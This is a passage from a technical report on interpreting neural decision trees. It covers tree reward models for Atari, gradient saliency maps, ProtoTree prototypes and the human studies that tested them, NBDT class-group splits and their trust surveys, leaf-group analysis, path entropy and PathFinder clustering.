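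The trees for two Atari games had more surprising flaws. Each split had its own small image network, so Kalra and Brown couldn't read the weights as a filter. Instead, they compared the frames with the highest and lowest gate values. In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with many missing bricks but showed no sign of detecting the ball hitting a brick. In Beam Rider, it gave a reward of 0 to frames with the yellow flash that marks a destroyed enemy, apparently because it didn't distinguish this flash from the similar one that marks a lost life. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on a neural network's reward did the same, but only the tree made the problem visible in advance.

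Kalra and Brown trained agents on both the soft reward, averaged over all leaves, and the reward from the most probable leaf alone. The pole and digit figures are means. The Atari figures are averages of the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of a few extreme runs.

| Environment | Soft reward | Most probable leaf | Neural network reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, score out of 200 | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
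| Digits 0 to 3, share of best possible return | 98.06% | 95.27% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0 to 9, share of best possible return | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Breakout, with balance penalty | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Breakout, without balance penalty | 12.8 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider, with balance penalty | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |
| Beam Rider, without balance penalty | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

The single-leaf reward worked well enough for the pole but lost a few points on the digits. In the Atari games, results varied widely between runs, but the soft reward usually did better, and both did much worse than the network's reward. Kalra and Brown suspect that the single-leaf reward gives the agent too little guidance. It changes only when the most probable leaf changes, so most actions don't affect it, while the soft reward rises gradually as the state approaches a better leaf. These gradual changes help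 the agent learn, but they come from averaging over all the leaves, so no single path describes them.

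## Reading splits on learned image features

A split placed after a backbone has one weight per learned feature, so its weights can't be drawn as a filter. Anyone with the model can follow the path by checking whether w·h(x) + b is above zero at each split, but the conditions have no names, so a reader can't tell whether the image needed a red throat, a round outline or a patch of sky.

Researchers have tried to give meaning to splits on learned features by mapping the pixels that affect a gate, linking each split to a piece of a training image, and describing a split by the classes on either side of it.

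### Maps of the pixels that affect a gate

For each split on an image's most probable path through a trained tree, Li and Cheng compute the gradient of the gate with respect to the pixels, ∂g/∂x, and draw it as an image, which they call a decision saliency map. Each value shows how fast the gate would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. (Their gate gives the probability of going left, so their signs are the reverse of those in this report.) The method uses ordinary backpropagation, continued past the first layer to the pixels, and needs no retraining.

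Li and Cheng drew these maps for their depth-9 trees. The tree for handwritten digits used a small image network as its backbone and classified 99.3% of test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the tree reached 92.4% accuracy with a VGG16 backbone and 93.4% with ResNet50. In the sampled images, the object usually affected the gates more than the background did, and the brightest spots often moved from one split to the next. They conclude that different regions of the image matter for different turns. They didn't measure how often this happens, or whether the maps help anyone predict a turn.

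The chain rule shows what such a map contains:

∂g/∂x = β · g · (1 − g) · ∂z/∂x.

In a tree on raw pixels, ∂z/∂x is w, so every image gets the same map, which is the filter that Frosst and Hinton drew. Only the map's overall strength varies. When the tree takes its features from a backbone, ∂z/∂x depends on the image. Two photographs at the same split can then have quite different maps, and neither defines what the split tests.

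The factor g(1 − g), which also slows the training of one-sided splits, makes the maps faintest where the split is most certain. A program that stretches every map to the full range of colours hides this difference, so each map should appear with its gate value. Taking the gradient of z instead of g removes the factor.

A more serious problem is that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but the reader wants to know what put the image on this side of the split. Suppose a learned feature h counts the red pixels r on a bird's throat and levels off at 20, so h = min(r/20, 1). The split sends an image right when h is above 0.5. A bird with 60 red pixels goes right because of its red throat, but changing the colour of one pixel leaves h at 1, so the gradient map is blank over the whole throat. A bird with only 15 red pixels gets a bright map there, although its throat is less red.

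A bright spot over the beak gives only a location. The split could be testing the beak's colour, its curve or the edge between beak and sky. *NBDT* similarly objects that saliency maps in general can't expose a model that uses the right object for the wrong reasons. Decision saliency maps are therefore most useful for identifying suspect splits. An important split should be investigated if its map is bright only in the background, but a bright map over the bird doesn't confirm that the split tests any particular concept.

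### Splits that look for a patch

In ProtoTree, the model of Nauta and colleagues, every split tests for one learned image part, called a prototype. The backbone turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and for the bird images each cell holds 256 numbers. A prototype is also a list of 256 numbers, which gradient descent adjusts together with the backbone. The split measures the distance from the prototype to all 49 cells and keeps the smallest distance, d. The gate is

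g = exp(−d).

An exact match gives a gate value of 1. The value falls to 0.5 at a distance of ln 2 (about 0.693), to 0.14 at 2 and to 0.01 at 4.6. Going right means the prototype is present in the image, and going left means it is absent. On the greedy path, "present" therefore means that some cell lies within 0.693 of the prototype. This is a close match, because all the numbers in a cell lie between 0 and 1 and two cells can be up to √256 = 16 apart.

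This gate makes the path probability easy to work out from the distances. Along a path with only right turns, the exponentials multiply to

P = exp(−(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)),

so such a path holds more than half the probability only if its distances add up to less than 0.693. With five turns, that is an average of less than 0.14. Each left turn multiplies the path probability by 1 − exp(−d), which reaches 0.95 only when the nearest cell is about 3.0 away. An image at a distance of 0.6 counts as containing the prototype, but 45% of its probability still goes the other way.

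After training, a prototype is an unnamed list of numbers. Nauta and colleagues search the training images for the cell closest to it, replace the prototype with that cell's numbers, and show the matching image patch in the tree. This hardly changes the model, because the closest cell was on average 0.002 away in the bird tree and 0.0005 away in the car tree. Moving a prototype by 0.002 can change a gate by at most 0.002, and the bird tree was about as accurate as before. The displayed patch is therefore part of the model's computation, unlike a saliency map, which is added afterwards.

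It is less certain what the patch has in common with the test image. Nauta and colleagues describe one path as finding a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye, which identifies a scarlet tanager. Those descriptions come from people who looked at the patches. The 256 numbers may combine colour, shape and texture, and the picture does not show which of these produced the match. The rectangle around the patch is also only approximate. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) points out that, in a similar way of drawing prototypes, a cell's numbers depend on a much larger area of the image than the highlighted region suggests.

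An accurate condition would be "the closest part of this image is 0.41 away from this training patch, so the gate is 0.66". An explanation should label "the bird has a red chest" as an interpretation.

### From 511 splits to a path of eight

The bird tree starts with nine levels and 511 splits. To prune the near-uniform leaves, Nauta and colleagues remove every leaf whose highest class probability is at most 0.01; an even spread over the 200 species would give 0.005. If this removes everything on one side of a split, they remove the split too, because it has nothing left to separate. Pruning removed 60.5% of the splits in the bird tree and 90.5% of the 2,047 splits in an eleven-level car tree. Accuracy on the birds fell by about 0.01 percentage points.

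A path through the pruned bird tree contains three to nine splits, with an average of 8.3. That is much less to read than an explanation from ProtoPNet, an earlier network that compares each image with 2,000 prototypes, ten per species, and adds up the weighted similarities. ProtoTree was also more accurate, at 82.2% compared with 79.2%, but the tree structure may not explain the gain, because ProtoTree's backbone was larger and had first been trained on photographs of plants and animals. Five ProtoTrees together reached 87.2%, but each explanation could then include up to 45 prototypes.

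Paths can be short partly because a tree can use the absence of a feature as evidence, but this can produce odd reasons for correct answers. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained a two-level ProtoTree on artificial images, each containing three solid shapes. One class consisted of a cone, a torus and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). The path to this class took the "absent" branch twice, at a prototype showing part of an icosphere and at one showing a sphere. The tree reached the class by ruling out the other two classes, and treated the icosphere as absent even though the image contained one.

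Prototypes can also show background. One prototype on a path for a white-breasted nuthatch showed sky. Another split used a green leaf to separate the gray catbird from the black tern, which the training photographs usually show against sky or water. Nauta and colleagues consider it an advantage that people can find such biases, and they suggest that a person could replace an unwanted prototype with a better patch. The path makes the leaf visible, which a list of weights would not. It is not known whether the tree would stay accurate with a hand-picked patch.

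They also found that prototypes near the root are often less clear than those near the leaves. This is likely in any tree of this kind, because a patch near the root divides dozens of species into two groups, and the best patch for dividing them may not be typical of either group. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Oral Lesion Diagnosis through Prototypical Instances Identification* (2025) describes PivotTree, which uses "discriminative" examples to send inputs left or right and "representative" examples to show what the inputs at a node are like. PivotTree chooses its splits greedily from whole training examples instead of learning them by gradient descent, but a tree layer could also show a few typical images next to each prototype.

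Newer models have kept ProtoTree's basic form. FishProtoNet, from *An interpretable framework using foundation models for fish sex identification* (2026), determines the sex of delta smelt with a three-layer tree. Its explanation shows each prototype on the path with its source image and marks it "present" or "absent" according to a similarity threshold. The short path is easy to follow, but these labels don't show how close the similarity was to the threshold, so the explanation should also include the similarity score and the threshold.

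*What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025) extends ProtoTree to two types of data. Each split compares the input with a prototype for each type, and a learned weight determines how much each comparison affects the choice of branch. A reader needs that weight to interpret the path, because the picture of the image prototype explains very little of the choice when the non-image data has almost all the weight. The model trains with soft routing and uses hard routing afterwards, so its developers also need to check that the two agree.

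### Whether people see the same similarity

A prototype explains a turn in the path only if people can see why the image matches it. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption on ProtoPNet, using three backbones and the same bird dataset. If the assumption holds, patches that the network scores as similar should look alike to a person, and vice versa. The paper found exceptions in both directions.

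For the first claim, they took a photograph of a bird in which the network had correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head. They then searched for small changes to the pixels, of at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, that would move the match somewhere else. In one example, the network matched the prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before. The altered photograph looked the same to a person, and the network still predicted the right species, so checking only the predicted class would have missed the change.

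In the second experiment, which needed no deliberate attack, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the images of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files and trained the network on the mixed set. When they tested it on uncompressed images of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell, although the compressed and uncompressed versions looked nearly identical. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, but its prototypes showed only birds. Something similar could happen to a network trained on hospital scans if the healthy and diseased scans came from different machines.

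ProtoTree could plausibly have the same weaknesses, since its prototypes are also points in a learned feature space, but Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test ProtoTree. A changed similarity could matter more in a hard ProtoTree, where it can send the image into a different subtree, than in ProtoPNet, which adds up many similarities. However, when Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped test images or rotated them by 25°, ProtoTree's paths didn't change, while some of ProtoPNet's closest matches switched to prototypes from other classes.

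In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the largest human study, recruiting 950 people online for 19 experiments of 50 people each. They compared ProtoTree with ProtoPNet and two methods that explain a prediction with a heatmap, Grad-CAM and BagNet. In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they picked the correct class out of four. The researchers hid the species' names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations.

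| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers images that the model had classified correctly. ProtoTree's result, 33.8%, is the lowest, but its task was different. In a pilot, participants found the full tree overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues showed them the model's path up to the last two splits and let them make those two decisions. Guessing would give 25%, and judging each of the two prototypes correctly about 58% of the time would give 33.8%.

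Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the image. The correlation between their ratings and ProtoTree's similarity scores was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. When Kim and colleagues instead asked for the first step on the path that participants disagreed with, accuracy was 52.8%, which is not reliably better than a coin toss. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so their difficulty was with the conditions rather than with how decision trees work.

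Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise the design of this study. People interpret a fine-grained similarity scale differently, so their ratings are unreliable, which would lower the correlation even if people and the model broadly agreed. The rectangles around the prototypes can cover parts of the bird that hardly affected the match. The study also used only one dataset for the prototype models. Another possible problem is that the tree in the study had 511 splits, the number before pruning, so participants may have seen prototypes that Nauta and colleagues would have removed.

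Davoodi and colleagues also object that participants may not have known the differences between 200 bird species. This is less convincing, since Kim and colleagues chose birds and hid the names to stop people from using such knowledge. Davoodi and colleagues find the study's handling of other prototype models unfaithful, but they accept its two main tasks as adequate for ProtoTree because these tasks followed the tree's structure.

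Their own study replaced the ratings with a choice between two examples, "both", or "none". The images showed an outline of the region that affected the match instead of a rectangle, and only people who had passed a test could take part. The study used birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their relatives. Participants accepted 89.56% of ProtoTree's prototypes as showing a relevant part of the subject, compared with 65.50% for ProtoPNet. But when they saw a ProtoTree prototype next to the region it had matched in a new image, they found the two similar in only 34.97% of cases. The best of the seven methods reached 42.98%.

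A second study, with a different design, better pictures and easier questions, also found that people usually don't see the matches behind ProtoTree's similarity scores. The objections to the earlier study are therefore not enough to defend those scores. The second study did find that the patches themselves are mostly sensible. A reader who sees a clear picture of a wing in the tree may easily assume that the new image has a similar wing, but in about two thirds of cases people would reject that comparison after seeing both.

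Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested whether 15 people could name a class from its prototypes alone. They chose ten everyday classes so that participants wouldn't need expert knowledge of birds. Participants named the class correctly 55% of the time for ProtoTree and 98% of the time for ProtoPNet. Participants found 20% of ProtoTree's prototypes completely useful, compared with 27% for ProtoPNet.

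This test favours ProtoPNet, because each of its prototypes belongs to one class. ProtoTree shares prototypes between classes, and those near the root help separate broad groups. On the path for a snowmobile, most of the prototypes suggested an aeroplane, and only the last one, which showed snow, pointed to the right class. The 55% therefore shows that a row of prototypes, presented without the image and the tree, describes a class poorly. It doesn't measure whether people could follow the path with the test image in front of them. *ProtoMask* (2025) notes the same trade-off in prototype networks generally, since a shared prototype can represent more general features but may also be more complex.

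### Splits between groups of classes

The meaning of each split in a neural-backed decision tree comes from the classes below it. The tree starts with a trained network whose last layer has one weight vector w_k for each class k. The network scores each class by taking the dot product of w_k and the features h(x), and normally picks the class with the highest score. *NBDT* turns the weight vectors into a tree in four steps.

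1. Make each class a leaf and give it the vector w_k.
2. Join the two classes whose vectors point in the most similar directions, then keep joining the most similar classes or groups until a single tree remains.
3. Give each group the average of the vectors of its classes.
4. At each split, compute the score of both groups and turn the two scores into probabilities with a softmax.

With n_L and n_R as the average vectors of the left and right groups, the gate works out to

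g(x) = σ((n_R − n_L)·h(x)).

This is an oblique split on the learned features. Because averaging the vectors also averages their scores, the image goes right if the classes on the right have a higher average score than those on the left. No other split behind a backbone in this chapter can be described so briefly and exactly.

However, averaging can make the tree predict a different class from the network. Suppose the scores are 6 for cat, 0 for dog, 3.5 for car and 4 for truck, so the network predicts cat. The tree compares the averages, 3 for the animals and 3.75 for the vehicles, and gives the vehicle side a probability of 0.68. The path to truck then has a probability of 0.42 and the path to cat 0.32, so the tree predicts truck.

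The tree supervision loss trains the network to avoid such conflicts. It is

L = a · (cross-entropy of the network's usual output) + c · (cross-entropy of the path probabilities).

During training, c rises from 0 to 0.5 for the CIFAR datasets and to 5 for the larger ones, while a falls. Each leaf stands for exactly one class, so the second cross-entropy is −log of the path probability of the true class. The path probability is a product, so its log is a sum, and the loss adds one penalty for every turn on the correct path. The root is on the path to every class, so every training image helps to train it. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, a tree reached 45.51% without this loss and 64.23% with it.

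The table shows the accuracy of the most probable path. The last column shows the accuracy of the same network, trained with the tree supervision loss, when it uses its ordinary last layer instead of the tree.

| Dataset and backbone | Original network | Tree | Retrained network without the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 75.92% | 77.09% | 76.96% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.97% | 82.87% |
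| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 64.13% | 64.23% | 66.55% |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | 67.65% | 67.72% | 68.51% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 77.23% | 76.60% | – |

The trees roughly match the original networks and sometimes beat them. But the retrained networks did about as well as the trees on CIFAR-100 and better on TinyImageNet, so the gains seem to come from the additional training objective rather than from predicting with a tree. The small loss of accuracy is still encouraging for someone who needs decision paths.

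### How well the labels fit

A description such as "higher average score for these 23 classes than for those 40" is exact but hard to understand, so *NBDT* labels each group with a term from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. The label is the most specific term that covers every class in the group. For example, a group of dogs and cats is labeled "mammal". The label is based on the class names, without any examination of which features the split uses.

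Some groups have no good name in WordNet. The clustering might join fish and boats because both appear in water, or pencils and wires because both are cylindrical. The most specific WordNet term that covers such a group is likely to be as vague as "object". Building the tree from WordNet itself gives every group a name, but it lowered accuracy from 77.09% to 74.08% on CIFAR-100 and from 64.23% to 60.26% on TinyImageNet, because things with related names don't always look alike.

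*NBDT* tests the labels directly. If a split really separates animals from vehicles, it should also sort kinds of animals and vehicles that were not in its training data. The tree was trained only on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then tested on images of other classes from TinyImageNet. For comparison, *NBDT* also checks whether the original network's predicted class belongs to the right group.

| Label of the split | Unseen classes | Original network | Tree |
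|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

The first row is the fairest comparison. Every class in CIFAR-10 is either an animal or a vehicle, so the network and the split chose between the same two groups. For the narrower splits, the network could also predict a class outside both groups, which put it at a disadvantage if the test counted those predictions as wrong. The network's 45.50% in the second row suggests that the test did, because random guessing between the two groups would give about 50%.

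The tree's own figures matter more for reading paths. The split labelled "animal or vehicle" sorts 74.79% of unfamiliar animals and vehicles correctly, so it has learned something that generalises beyond its training classes. It still sends about one in four to the wrong side, so the label is a useful but approximate name for what it tests. The label "placental or vertebrate" has little support, because its split is correct only 54.89% of the time. That label is also confusing, because placental mammals are vertebrates too, and the second group contains the other vertebrates in the training set.

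For familiar classes, a reader can trust the list of classes on each side of a split because it follows from how the tree is built. The label needs a test like this one before anyone uses it to explain a new kind of image. Even a label that passes describes only the result of the split, not the image features that produce it. For example, a split could separate animals from vehicles largely by detecting grass and roads.

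### Trust in class-group paths

*NBDT* also reports three surveys of how people use these paths. Each used models trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the tree's path with a saliency map from an ordinary network.

In the first survey, participants saw explanations for three images and had to find the one the model had misclassified. The tree's explanation gave the groups on the path and their probabilities, such as "Animal (90%), Mammal (95%)", but left out the final class. Participants found the misclassified image in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and in 87 of 600 with saliency maps.

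*NBDT* presents this as an almost threefold improvement, but picking one of three images at random would find about 200 errors. The tree's explanations were only modestly better than guessing, at 39.5% compared with 33.3%. Most of the gap between the tree and the saliency maps arose because the maps led people to the wrong image. A map that neatly outlines the object may look convincing even when the class is wrong.

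The tree was also at a disadvantage because participants couldn't see the last split, where about 37% of its errors happen. If they guessed on those errors and the survey's images were typical, they still found only about 43% of the errors that were visible on the path. The probabilities may also have helped more than the group names, because a turn with a probability of 55% stands out even to someone who ignores the names.

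The second survey used images so blurred that only 163 of 600 responses (27.2%) named the right class. Another round added two predictions that always disagreed, one from the tree, shown with its path, and one from the original network, shown with its saliency map. The tree was right for 30% of the images, the network for another 30%, and neither for the remaining 40%. With these predictions, 255 of 600 responses (42.5%) were correct. Participants agreed with the tree in 312 responses (52%), with the network in 167 (28%) and with neither in 119.

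*NBDT* takes the 52% as a sign of greater trust in the model. Such trust helps if people follow the tree when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The survey gives only totals, but the tree was right in about 180 of the 600 cases, so at least 132 of the 312 agreements were with a wrong prediction. Across both models, 479 responses followed one of the predictions and only 255 responses were correct, so at least 224 responses followed a wrong prediction.

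Participants could still tell good predictions from bad ones to some extent. If they had agreed with the tree 52% of the time and with the network 28% of the time regardless of which was right, at most 32% of their answers could have been correct, but they reached 42.5%. The path may not be the reason, because they could make out something in the blurred image, and two suggested classes are easier to choose between than ten. The survey had no group that saw the two predictions without any explanation, so its results don't show how much the path added.

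People followed the tree almost twice as often as the network, but this brought no advantage on average because both models were right equally often. The preference for the tree looks more like over-reliance than useful trust, since the form of the explanation persuaded people without making the prediction more likely to be correct.

The third survey supports the same conclusion. Participants chose which of two "experts" to trust, one explaining itself with a path and the other with a saliency map, and this time both had made the same prediction. Of the 374 people who picked an expert, 65.9% chose the one that showed a path. The share was higher, at 73.5%, when the shared prediction was wrong and neither expert deserved trust. Kim and colleagues similarly found that people believed ProtoTree's wrong predictions almost as often as its right ones.

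## Finding which inputs the model treats alike

How much a reader can learn from the inputs that end at the same leaf depends on what those inputs share besides the path.

### Leaf groups as a partition

Let ℓ(x) be the leaf where the path for input x ends, using either the greedy path for every input or the most probable path for every input. Two inputs x and x′ are in the same leaf group when ℓ(x) = ℓ(x′). This is an equivalence relation because it is defined by equality, so the leaf groups partition the inputs, meaning every input belongs to exactly one group.

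Ordinary similarity lacks the third property. If two photographs count as similar when they differ by at most one step in brightness, photograph A can be similar to B, and B to C, while A and C differ by two steps and so are not similar.

Inputs that share only their first few turns also form groups, and each of these larger groups contains whole leaf groups. Li and colleagues contrast neural networks, which learn hierarchical representations, with decision trees, which learn hierarchical clusters.

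With oblique splits and the greedy rule, each leaf group is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the group stays inside it. This follows because when w·x + b is above zero for two points, it is above zero everywhere on the line between them, and the same holds for values below zero. The group is convex in the space where the splits are applied. With a backbone, that space contains learned features, so two photographs in one group can have similar features and look nothing alike.

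### What members of a group share

In a hard tree with constant leaves, all members of a leaf group get exactly the same output. Inputs in different leaf groups can also get the same output, as when the credit tree refuses applicants at three different leaves.

In a soft tree, inputs that share a greedy path can get quite different outputs. The input in the earlier worked example has gates of 0.45, 0.48 and 0.90, a greedy path to leaf A and a mixture prediction of 0.572. A second input with gates of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.50 also has a greedy path to A, but its mixture prediction is 0.868. Both inputs are on the same side of every boundary on the path, but the second is much farther from each one.

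Leaves can also be small networks. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Fast Feedforward Networks*, replace a network layer with a binary tree of this kind. During training, the layer mixes the outputs of all leaves. After training, it rounds every gate and runs only one leaf for each input. The same weights then process every input in a leaf group but can produce a different output for each. The group therefore shows which part of the model handled an input, but not what that part did with it.

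Finally, even if the tree is hard and its leaves are constant, members can get different predictions if a connection bypasses the tree, such as when the tree is in the middle of a network and later layers also receive the original features. Without such a connection, later layers receive only the leaf's output, so a hard tree with constant leaves makes the rest of the network treat all members alike.

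### Comparing whole lists of path probabilities

For a soft tree, a better comparison uses the path probabilities of all leaves. Define the distance between two inputs as

D(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ |P_ℓ(x) − P_ℓ(x′)|.

D is 0 when the two lists are identical and 2 when the inputs reach no common leaf. With sigmoid gates, D stays below 2 because every input reaches every node to some degree, as Fu, Javanmard and colleagues (2026) note in *BRANCH-MoE* for a similar tree that routes inputs to expert networks.

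This distance limits how far apart two mixture predictions can be. For class k, the predictions differ by

ŷ_k(x) − ŷ_k(x′) = Σ_ℓ (P_ℓ(x) − P_ℓ(x′)) Q_ℓ,k.

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and Q_ℓ,k is never negative. Adding up over the classes gives

Σ_k |ŷ_k(x) − ŷ_k(x′)| ≤ Σ_ℓ |P_ℓ(x) − P_ℓ(x′)| · Σ_k Q_ℓ,k = D(x, x′).

The last step holds because the class probabilities at each leaf add up to 1. For the two inputs at leaf A, D is 1.23 and the summed difference between their outputs is 0.59, which is well within the bound.

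D also corrects for a flaw in the leaf groups, which can misrepresent how similar two inputs are. In a tree with one split, inputs with gate values of 0.49 and 0.51 fall into different leaf groups, but D is only 0.04, so their outputs are nearly the same. The two inputs at leaf A, however, are in the same group even though D is 1.23.

A small difference between outputs, however, doesn't imply a small D. If two leaves store the same probabilities, and one input goes entirely to the first leaf while another goes entirely to the second, D is 2 but the outputs are identical. Averaging can also produce equal outputs. An input split evenly between leaves storing 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same prediction as an input that goes entirely to a leaf storing 0.5.

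The bound changes when leaves store something other than probabilities. For a single number such as a price, the differences P_ℓ(x) − P_ℓ(x′) add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from every leaf output leaves the difference between predictions unchanged. Taking the midpoint between the highest and lowest leaf outputs as that constant gives

|ŷ(x) − ŷ(x′)| ≤ ½ · D(x, x′) · (Q_max − Q_min).

If leaf prices range from 100,000 to 500,000, the predicted prices for two inputs at a distance of 0.04 can differ by up to 8,000. If the leaves are networks, even a distance of 0 between two inputs doesn't limit how much their outputs can differ, because each leaf's output depends on the input.

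D doesn't produce groups by itself, because "within 0.1 of each other" is not transitive, just as similar brightness is not. But D works well for finding comparable cases. A reader can list the ten inputs with the smallest D from the input that needs explaining, whichever side of a boundary they are on.

### Listing and inspecting the groups

The following procedure works for any tree layer.

1. Choose the path rule and a dataset, preferably one that the model has not trained on. Extract each input's path as before, and save the results together with the input's label.
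2. For every leaf, record the number of members, the share of each label and the spread of the final outputs. A wide spread means that the leaf alone doesn't determine the prediction.
3. Compare each label's share with its share in the whole dataset. A leaf where 60% of the images are dogs shows little if 60% of all the images are dogs.
4. Look at a random sample of members as well as those with the highest path probability. The latter usually make the group look more uniform than it is.
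5. Look separately at the members closest to a boundary, and record which leaf they would reach on the other side.
6. For two inputs in different groups, find the first split where their paths part. Below it they face different tests, so later turns are not comparable.
7. At that split, break down the difference in z. Because the shift b cancels, z(x) − z(x′) = Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), and each term shows how much one variable or learned feature contributed.

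The sixth step is reliable only with the greedy rule, because the most probable paths for two inputs can diverge at a split where both inputs are on the same side of the boundary.

Belcak and Wattenhofer suggest choosing the depth d before training so that 2ᵈ matches the number of regions wanted. They warn against "overfragmentation", in which each leaf learns too specific a rule from too few examples. When they doubled the number of single-neuron leaves from 16 to 32 on a dataset of handwritten postal digits, accuracy on the training data fell from 83.4% to 77.3%.

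### A group that joins birds and aeroplanes

Suppose a hard tree behind an image backbone classifies photographs as birds, aeroplanes or cats. A reader runs 100 test photographs of each class through it and gets these groups.

| Leaf | Turns | Birds | Aeroplanes | Cats | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left, left | 6 | 0 | 98 | Cat |
| B | left, right | 62 | 3 | 1 | Bird |
| C | right, left | 30 | 87 | 1 | Aeroplane |
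| D | right, right | 2 | 10 | 0 | Aeroplane |

The model classifies 257 of the 300 photographs correctly, and 31 of its 43 errors are at leaf C. The reader looks at the photographs there and finds that nearly all of them, birds and aeroplanes alike, show a small object against a clear sky. The birds at B are mostly in trees, and the three aeroplanes there are parked in front of a wood.

Next, we can compare a gull at C with a robin at B. Their paths split at the root, where z = 2.0h₁ + 0.3h₂ − 1.0. The gull has features (0.9, 0.2) and the robin (0.1, 0.6), so z is 0.86 for the gull and −0.62 for the robin. The difference is 1.48, to which h₁ contributes 1.60 and h₂ −0.12. The groups suggest that h₁ responds to sky, which the reader could test by editing the background of the gull photograph.

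The constructed case is plausible. *NBDT* points out that birds look more like planes than like cats to an image model, because birds and planes both appear in the sky, although a dictionary would group birds with cats.

The mix of labels showed the problem here only because the labels separate birds from aeroplanes. If the task had been to separate things that fly from things that don't, 117 of the 118 members of C would have shared a label, and the group would have looked almost perfect even though the tree could still be relying on the sky. A reader therefore has to look at a leaf's members even when their labels agree.

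### Path entropy and images with two plausible labels

Each leaf of a neural-backed decision tree stands for one class. When the model predicts the class of the most probable leaf, grouping images by that leaf is the same as grouping them by predicted class, so the groups add no information beyond the predictions. The certainty of the splits on the path is more informative.

The entropy of a split with gate g, measured in bits, is

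H(g) = −g log₂ g − (1 − g) log₂(1 − g).

A gate's entropy is 1 at g = 0.5 and approaches 0 as g approaches 0 or 1. A gate of 0.96 has an entropy of 0.24, and a gate of 0.55 has an entropy of 0.99. *NBDT* scores an image by subtracting the lowest entropy among its splits from the highest, and calls this idea "path entropy". A high score should mean that most splits on the path are clear and one is nearly tied. For example, an image of a cat and a dog could be clearly classified as an animal and a mammal, but nearly tied at the split between cats and dogs.

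Any two classes in such a tree are separated at exactly one split, so the location of the uncertain split also shows which groups of classes the model doesn't clearly separate. The entropy of the network's final class probabilities is a single number and doesn't show this.

*NBDT* illustrates the method with two pictures. One shows two different animals, and the other shows a "spug", a creature that could belong to either of two classes. For each picture, one split has a much lower probability than the rest (34.5% in one case and 55.2% in the other), while all the other splits are at 96% or more. The ordinary network gave its first choice 98% for one picture. For the other, it gave "cat" 80% and "dog" 18%, so its output already contained a hint of the second label.

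The other evidence is a panel of top-ranked photographs from ImageNet, scored by models trained on TinyImageNet. About half of the photographs with the highest path entropy contained two objects that could each justify a label, and the rest were apparently false alarms. The photographs with the most uncertain predictions from the ordinary network did not appear to have ambiguous labels. People judged this small, selected set by eye, and the comparison doesn't estimate how many ambiguous images the method misses. A split may also be uncertain because the object belongs to a class that the model never learned.

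The formula can also give the same score to a path that is uncertain at one gate and a path that is uncertain at almost every gate. Gate entropies of 0.99, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 score 0.75, and so do entropies of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.24. Subtracting the median entropy instead of the lowest gives 0.75 for the first path and 0 for the second, which fits the stated idea better. Either version is a reasonable way to choose images for a person to check.

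### Groups in networks without a tree

İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022), in *PathFinder*, find groups of inputs in a trained network without adding a tree layer or otherwise changing it. They run the training data through the network and record the activations, the numbers that each hidden layer outputs. They then cluster each layer's activations separately with the k-means algorithm, which assigns each input to the nearest of a chosen number of cluster centres. An input's "decision path" is its sequence of clusters from layer to layer.

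In a test on a network that classified 99.25% of handwritten test digits correctly, the method used 30 clusters for the second hidden layer and 15 for the third. Four paths covered 97.3% of the zeros. The paths started in four different clusters, each with 22% to 27% of the zeros, and met in a single cluster one layer later. The average images of the four starting clusters showed four styles of writing a zero. An ordinary leaf group would not show this merging, because branches in a tree never rejoin.

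Rare paths can reveal unusual inputs. A few zeros passed through a cluster made up almost entirely of sixes, and İrsoy and Alpaydın suggest inspecting such cases as outliers. In a network trained on photographs of faces, images labelled "rosy cheeks" came mainly from two clusters that differed in hair colour, so one label can cover groups that differ in a trait unrelated to the label.

The method also works on sequences. İrsoy and Alpaydın trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, on the pen movements of handwritten digits. The clusters at each step reflected the part of the digit drawn so far. Early on, 2, 3 and 7 shared a cluster because all three begin with a similar stroke at the top right. The 7s separated first, once the stroke had gone far enough down, and the 3s later separated from the 2s.

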